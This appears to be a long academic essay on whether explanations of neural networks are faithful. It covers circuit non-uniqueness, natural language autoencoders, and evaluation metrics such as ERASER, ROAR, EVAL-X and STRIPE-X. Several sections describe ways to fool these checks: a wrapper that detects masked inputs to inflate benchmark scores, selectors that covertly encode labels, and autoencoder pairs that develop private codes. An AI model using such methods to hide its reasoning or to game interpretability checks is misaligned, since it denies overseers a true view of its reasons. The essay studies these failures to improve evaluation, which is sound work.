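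### Whether there is one right way to divide a network

The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds, and how fine they are, depends on the settings researchers choose. A feature for complaints might split into one for complaints about length and another for complaints about acting. This casts doubt on the idea that each network has one true set of parts, which researchers sometimes imply when they speak of "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues argue that this variation is a problem only if we assume that one division must be correct. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which is the real level. On this view, we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and the best choice depends on our purpose.

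Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a model has a unique "ur-explanation", which is the model's computations over its learned representations. But they also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals, so the two views are closer than they look. For example, "it detects complaints" and "it detects complaints about length" can both be true descriptions of the same computation.

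Conflicting explanations are harder to reconcile when they have the same purpose and level of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), the same function our two flagging programs compute. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively.

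They first ran each possible sub-network, or circuit, on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activity of each neuron in a circuit. Each circuit had about 536 complete interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the function and looking for neurons that could carry out each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

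Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

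The circuit figures probably overstate the problem, because a circuit qualifies if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the full network doesn't depend on it. The 159 matches are better evidence because they passed intervention tests, though some place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network may simply contain spare copies of a step. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal justification for leaving any part out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. It is unclear how far the results apply to language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks to show why it would.

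If several mechanisms pass every test, we may be unable to give *the* reason for an output at that level of description. We know the network's arithmetic but not which algorithm it carries out. Suppose both flagging programs fit a network that didn't flag our review. We can't say whether a check for double praise prevented the flag or no check succeeded. But we can say that the network would have flagged the review if it hadn't praised the ending, because both programs imply this.

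The same rule applies to a selector. If one surviving explanation includes a verdict before the choice of words and another doesn't, nobody has shown that the selector only collected evidence. This may not matter to someone who just wants to predict or control the selector. Physicists, similarly, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as rival accounts with identical predictions. The difference between the explanations matters more to a user who wants to know why the model kept "disappointed".

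### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

A newer method produces descriptions of activations in ordinary English, with no separate labelling stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks that start as copies of the language model they want to study. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description. A reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

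error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The method's score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The description works like the bottleneck in a rationale model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective doesn't require the text to describe the activation, or even to be readable. They keep the descriptions readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, and then penalising it for drifting too far from that style.

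The descriptions have led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a couplet on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

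Both findings rest on checks other than the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score alone shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They imagine a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part of that description to reproduce the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. Similarly, "active on complaints, because the selector is gathering evidence" could score as well as "active on complaints, because the selector has already decided".

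Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related test by deleting single claims about the input text. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy, and they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a verbalizer for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive, but most false details evidently do not worsen the reconstruction.

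False wording can even help reconstruction. Dingeto also trained verbalizers on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on that wording much less. This is encoding again, with a whole description instead of a highlight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of it in their models, where translating the descriptions into French lowered the score only slightly.

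*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a verbalizer may score well at reconstruction even when few of its claims are true. In one experiment, a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on deliberately false descriptions and then given the usual reconstruction training. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal start, although another model judged 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. It probably scored well because the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reconstruction training. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64 per cent of claims about themes and 24 per cent of claims about details judged plausible.

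Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in three other families of models. To address this, Chen trained the verbalizer on how well its description narrows down the range of possible activations, not just on how close a single estimate comes to the actual one. This slowed the increase, and the descriptions remained just as useful for predicting behaviour.

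Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made claims about the text more accurate, but doing it for longer made the descriptions vague. Their results also show that the descriptions can contain useful information, since Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay.

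Another of their tests comes closer to testing for a reason. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine whether it had from a description of the model's activation at the square. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the attempted improvements to the method helped much.

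Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, we might describe the selector's state with complete accuracy and still not know whether it would have kept "disappointed" if the film had been about Hawaii. We would have to change the word to "Hawaii" and run the selector again.

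## What evaluations measure and what they leave unproved

Researchers usually evaluate highlights, too, by changing an input and running the model again. They delete the highlighted words, or everything except them, instead of swapping "Iran" for "Hawaii", and record how the prediction changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The best-known scores of this kind come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and x \ r the text without them. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. Then

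sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

If the highlighted words produced the prediction, the model should be almost as confident when it receives only those words, so a low sufficiency value is good. It should be much less confident without them, so a high comprehensiveness value is good.

Suppose an ordinary classifier is 92 per cent confident that our film review is favourable, and an after-the-fact method highlights "acting is superb". From those three words alone the classifier is 88 per cent confident. From "A slow start, but the and the ending moved me" it is 80 per cent confident. So

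sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12

The sufficiency value is excellent, but the comprehensiveness value is poor because the praise for the ending remains after the highlighted words are deleted. If the highlight also included "ending moved me", the classifier would be left with "A slow start, but the and the". Its confidence might then fall to 25 per cent, which would raise comprehensiveness to 0.67. A low comprehensiveness value therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignored the acting. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make the same point about a classifier that needs only one of two features. Whichever feature the experimenter deletes first will seem useless.

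Readers also have to check the order in which a paper subtracts, since some later work reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found wider inconsistency in papers on explanation, which often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

Methods such as LIME give every word a score instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaging the results. They also report values for words ranked at random, which matters because deleting half of any text is likely to affect the prediction. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the random ranking. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, attention weights had a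 comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for the random ranking, and the two had identical sufficiency values.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these scores to rationale models, which they regard as "inherently faithful". The sufficiency score would have been uninformative anyway, because if we hold the mask fixed, the rationale is already the classifier's entire input. The classifier's confidence can't change, so the score is exactly zero. The word-counting model that highlights "A" would get the same perfect score. The benchmark therefore relies on the bottleneck argument without testing it.

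### Why deleting words makes strange texts

A classifier trained on complete reviews has probably never received anything like "A slow start, but the and the ending moved me". When its confidence falls from 92 to 80 per cent, the cause may be the missing praise or the broken grammar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A standard network correctly classified 76.68 per cent of intact test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the damaged images, but the original network couldn't use it.

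Their evaluation method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds on this result:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of them with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explanation method scores.

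Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences. Three popular methods did no better than a random ranking: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient. Two methods that combined estimates from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

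Retraining prevented a misleading drop in accuracy when Hooker and colleagues deleted features from a small artificial dataset. Only four of its 16 features were informative, and they deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if those 12 had mattered, but with retraining it stayed level until they started deleting the informative features.

A good ROAR score is evidence that the deleted pixels contained information about the correct label that the remaining pixels couldn't replace. It doesn't show that the original network used those pixels, because the test measures the accuracy of a different network. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a network relies on only one of two equally informative features. If we delete that feature, the new network learns to use the other and is just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly identified the first feature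 gets a poor ROAR score.

Retraining also brings back the problem of codes. When an evaluation trains a new network on only the highlighted parts, that network can learn whatever code the selector uses, as Jethani and colleagues point out. For the word-counting model, the new network would learn that one word means "positive", and the highlights would get an excellent score.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, last revised 2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a simpler way to improve a ROAR score, which is to blur the importance maps. A blurring filter uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of deleted pixels. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults.

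The shape of the deleted area is probably the reason. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so an image with scattered holes is still legible, while one large hole can remove the whole object. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a network to choose the pixels. New networks trained on the results reached 71 per cent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is therefore a much better explanation than the scattered pixels.

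They also give a minimal example with two coin tosses, in which the label copies the first coin. An importance map points to the first coin or the second, depending on which network it describes, and each happens half the time. After we delete the coin it points to, a new classifier can still be right 75 per cent of the time. If the map instead always points to the first coin, the new classifier can only guess. The map's score therefore improves, although the map no longer depends on the network.

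### A wrapper that raises the score

Retraining avoids testing a network on strange inputs, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics still depend on such inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this dependence by wrapping an existing classifier. A detector inside the wrapper learns to distinguish complete reviews, highlights alone, and reviews with the highlights removed. For the last two, it also learns which label the classifier had predicted.

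If the input is a complete review, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns its answer. If the input is only the highlight, the wrapper returns 100 per cent confidence in the predicted label, and if the highlight has been removed, it returns zero. For our film review, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.12 to 0.92 and sufficiency would improve from 0.04 to −0.08. These are the best possible values for a classifier that is 92 per cent confident on the complete review.

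The table gives comprehensiveness on real film reviews, where each method highlighted a tenth of the words.

| Source of highlights | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. But random highlights with the wrapper outscored LIME without it, and the wrapper reversed the ranking of the three real methods. Sufficiency changed much less, because the original classifier was already about 86 per cent confident when it received only the highlights.

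A score is evidence for a claim only if we would expect a different score if the claim were false. Here, the classifier processes complete reviews exactly as before, so the attention highlights are no more faithful at a score of 0.89 than they were at 0.18. The difference comes entirely from how the classifier handles reviews with words removed, which occur only during the evaluation. A comprehensiveness score can therefore be high because the highlighted words mattered or because the model reacts to missing words in a way that raises the score.

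Nobody adds such a wrapper by accident, so the scores still have some use. If we compare LIME with random highlights on one ordinary classifier, the classifier's quirks affect both methods, so a large difference in their scores is probably meaningful. Comparisons between different models are much less reliable. A developer who keeps whichever of 50 trained models has the best comprehensiveness score may unknowingly be selecting for the wrapper's behaviour.

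Hsia and colleagues mention a proposal by Peter Hase and colleagues to include randomly masked texts in the training data. A fall in the classifier's confidence is then less likely to be a reaction to unfamiliar input. But a model could still be designed to treat masked texts differently. People can often tell a chosen highlight from a random set of words, so a detector might learn to do so too.

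### An evaluator that never learns the code

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X for models in which a selector might pass the answer to the classifier. EVAL-X trains a separate network, the evaluator, to predict the true label from texts or images with a random half of their features removed. The evaluator then receives only the features that the selector chose. Like the classifier in REAL-X, it was not trained on the selector's choices, so it could not have learned their patterns.

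This test exposed L2X's single-pixel code for handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues also applied it to chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Using only the selected regions, L2X's own classifier labelled about 75 per cent of the images correctly, but the evaluator labelled only about 54 per cent correctly, which is close to guessing. The selected regions evidently contained little that would help anyone else make the diagnosis.

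A good EVAL-X score supports the claim that the displayed words or pixels are themselves evidence for the label. It doesn't rule out that the selector determined the label first and then selected words or pixels to match, as Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector does. Hsia and colleagues showed this by taking a classifier's predicted label and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data.

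Suppose "superb" is eight times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, and "slow" is twice as common in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones. The procedure highlights "superb" if the classifier labels our film review "positive" and "slow" if it labels the review "negative". Because the procedure uses only the label and a table of word frequencies, it would highlight the same word even if the classifier had chosen that label by counting commas.

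On real film reviews, the classifier was right 92.5 per cent of the time. The evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time from ten words chosen in this way and 92.4 per cent from 100. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than ten per cent as the sign of a code, so the ten-word and 100-word highlights passed. With only one word, the evaluator's accuracy fell to 61.5 per cent, which the test would have flagged as a sign of a code.

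If the selector's designer can use the evaluator, one word is enough to pass the test, because the selector can try the words one at a time until the evaluator gives the desired label. Without direct access, Hsia and colleagues trained imitations of the evaluator, let them vote on the words, and passed the test with highlights of 50 words or more.

Common explanation methods can also unintentionally make a label look too certain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that methods such as LIME and SHAP explain one chosen label and give low scores to features that count against it. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the full record indicates a 55 per cent chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the highlight leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80 per cent.

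They prove that a highlight chosen with access to the true label can predict that label better than the entire input, which inflates any evaluation based on prediction. Choosing the highlight from the model's predicted label prevents this on average, but in individual cases the predicted label can still look more likely than it is. They therefore prefer methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all the labels. For the hospital note, such a method would tend to keep "denies", since it brings the probability back towards 55 per cent.

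### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues ask what an evaluation would have to do to catch encoding, in which the choice of words carries information beyond the words themselves. They define two standards:

- An evaluation is a weak detector if no selection that encodes can achieve the best possible score.
- It is a strong detector if every selection that doesn't encode scores higher than every selection that does.

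In their three-bit example, the label y usually copies a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and the encoding selector shows whichever bit y copies but never c. ROAR gives this selector a perfect score. When c = 1, the selector shows a, so ROAR deletes a and leaves b and c. But b is then unrelated to y, and c alone doesn't make either label more likely. The same is true of a and c when c = 0. The retrained network can therefore only guess, and under ROAR this counts as proof that the selector found everything important. The selector did find everything that was informative once c was known, but it didn't show c.

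ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector. Nor is a score that Puli and colleagues call FRESH, which removes the selected features altogether and checks how well the others predict the label. (This is different from Jain and colleagues' rationale model of the same name.)

EVAL-X is a weak detector. We can check this by scoring each selection with the average natural logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator gives to the true label. A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are more negative. The evaluator gives the bit it receives a 70 per cent chance of matching the label, but the bit that the encoding selector shows matches it 90 per cent of the time. The selector's score is therefore

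0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

A selector that always shows c gives the evaluator nothing to work with. It assigns each label a probability of 0.5, and the score is

ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The best selector shows c together with the bit that y copies. The evaluator can then assign 90 per cent probability to the likelier value of y, and the score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. The encoding selector can't reach this, so the best score excludes encoding. But the encoding selector's −0.44 still beats the −0.69 of a selector that doesn't encode, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. This matters whenever rationales have to be short. If the selector may show only one bit, −0.44 is the best score available, and optimising for EVAL-X can produce the encoding selector.

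### Adding a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × φ

Here φ measures how much we learn about the label from the selector's choice of these features, once we know their values. φ is zero if the selection doesn't encode. The weight α determines how heavily encoding counts, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20 in their experiments.

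For the encoding selector, suppose again that we know a = 1. If we don't know what the selector chose, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7, and the uncertainty is 0.611 in natural-log units. If we also learn whether it chose a, the probability becomes 0.9 or 0.5, with uncertainties of 0.325 and 0.693. The two cases are equally likely, so the average uncertainty is 0.509. φ is therefore 0.611 − 0.509, or about 0.102, and with α = 20 the penalty is about 2.04.

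| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that y copies | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Only the bit that y copies | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |

A selection that doesn't encode can never score below the value for knowing only how common each label is, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. A lower score therefore indicates encoding if the estimates are good, but a higher one doesn't rule it out, because α may be too small. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any pair of selections where only one encodes, a large enough α gives the non-encoding selection the higher score, but how large α must be depends on the pair. In the three-bit example, an α of about 2.5 is enough to push the encoding selector below −0.69. A selection that encodes only slightly would need a much larger α.

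Tests on images gave similar results. Puli and colleagues combined photographs of cats and dogs with patches of colour, and the colour determined which photograph supplied the label. ROAR gave the same score to a selection that showed only the relevant photograph as to one that also showed the colour. EVAL-X ranked the selection without the colour above a fixed patch (−0.41 against −0.61), while STRIPE-X ranked it below (−0.87 against −0.61). When Puli and colleagues trained Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X to select one patch, it left out the colour for every image.

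Strong detection is a strange standard for usefulness because it ranks every selector that encodes at all below one that always shows c, which tells the reader nothing about the label. Even the selector that keeps "acting is superb" encodes to some degree, so a true strong detector would have to rank it below one that highlights the first word of every review. STRIPE-X is better used to find concealed information than to choose the best rationale.

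The score also depends on trained networks, which can be wrong. Puli and colleagues construct a case with two inputs of pure noise and an evaluator that has mistakenly learned to predict 1 for one of them and 0 for the other. If a selector shows the first input whenever the label is 1 and the second whenever it is 0, it gets a perfect EVAL-X score with this evaluator.

### Rationales that a language model selects

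Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to score the lists Llama 3 gave of the words it had relied on. These lists often left out the sentence that determined which adjective described the film, and STRIPE-X detected this without using knowledge of how the reviews were constructed. On the five most common selections, the score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

One review described the writer's day as resplendent and the film as hollow, and the model listed only "hollow". When the final sentence was replaced with an instruction for the reader to reverse the adjectives, the model listed only "resplendent".

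The score supports the claim that these lists leave out information about the label, but it doesn't establish how the model reached its answers. Nothing restricted the model to using the listed words, so even if it had listed the final sentence, it could have written the list to fit an answer it reached some other way. The experiment also used only one model and one simple template, and a different prompt might have produced fuller lists. But the prompt asked for a complete list, so a request for brevity can't explain the omission.

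### Networks with random weights

An older kind of test checks whether an explanation changes when there is no longer anything to explain, without needing to score the quality of the highlights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two such tests on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to the prediction.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two checks. The first replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the layers, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about the images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

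Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed considerably in both checks. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they still marked plausible parts of the image after training on shuffled labels. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network. Maps from integrated gradients were harder to judge, because the pattern of positive and negative scores changed completely after several layers were randomized, even though the bird in the picture was still recognizable.

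If a method fails, its maps don't depend on what the network learned, so they can't explain it. If it passes, we know only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. A program that adds up all the weights and uses the total to pick words at random would also pass. So would an encoding selector, since its highlights would change if we scrambled its weights.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and the results gave no reason to prefer plain gradients over it. Maps for a picture of a single bird may look alike because there is only one thing to mark.

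Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers (2025)* randomises the layers of a new image classifier, finds that its maps change considerably, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes beyond the result, which shows that the maps depend on the network but not that they describe it accurately.

### Planting the evidence

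Researchers need a model whose reasons they already know to test whether an explanation is correct. They usually plant a feature in the training data, but this doesn't guarantee that they know which features the model uses. Zhou and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which all the dogs appeared against one kind of background and all the birds against another. The experimenters assumed that a correct explanation would mark only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it could classify the images from either the animal or the background alone, so the correct explanation was unknown.

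Their solution is to make the other evidence in the images less predictive of the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin toss, and altered every image labelled positive, for instance with a watermark or a change of brightness. Because the species no longer predicts the label, a network that is right more than 95 per cent of the time on new images must be using the alteration. The test also works when the labels are only partly random. If 80 per cent of them stay the same, a network that ignores the alteration can't be expected to get more than 80 per cent right, so one that reaches 95 per cent must be using it at least some of the time.

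A network can also recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the watermark's region as correct even in images without the watermark, which earlier tests often failed to do.

They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Correct maps for these networks should place almost all importance inside the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of importance inside it on average, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a map that spread importance at random.

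Good performance here supports the claim that a method can find a feature the network certainly used. But the method may find only local, artificial features like these and miss the subtler patterns that networks learn from natural data. *AttributionLab (2023)* makes the whole setting synthetic, which makes the right answer more certain but the setting less realistic. It presents its tests as a laboratory check before anyone uses a method in practice. In 2026, Young applied the same principle by planting hints in questions for language models, but he had to infer from a changed answer that the model had used the hint.

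Planting a feature can also reveal that the selector is signalling the label through its choice of words, a possibility the bottleneck argument overlooks. We could assign labels to film reviews by coin toss and insert the word "Tuesday" into every review labelled "positive". Suppose a rationale model then classifies 98 per cent of new reviews prepared the same way correctly, but for the positive ones it highlights phrases like "acting is superb" and leaves out "Tuesday". Since nothing else in the reviews predicts the label, the selector must have used "Tuesday" and passed the label to the classifier through the other words it chose.

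A selector that highlights "Tuesday" has shown the decisive evidence in a case where one word was enough. On a real review, where the right label depends on both a slow start and superb acting, the same kind of selector might still classify the review as positive first and then highlight only the praise. The selector used on real reviews would also differ from the one tested, because the experimenters had to train the tested one on the altered reviews.
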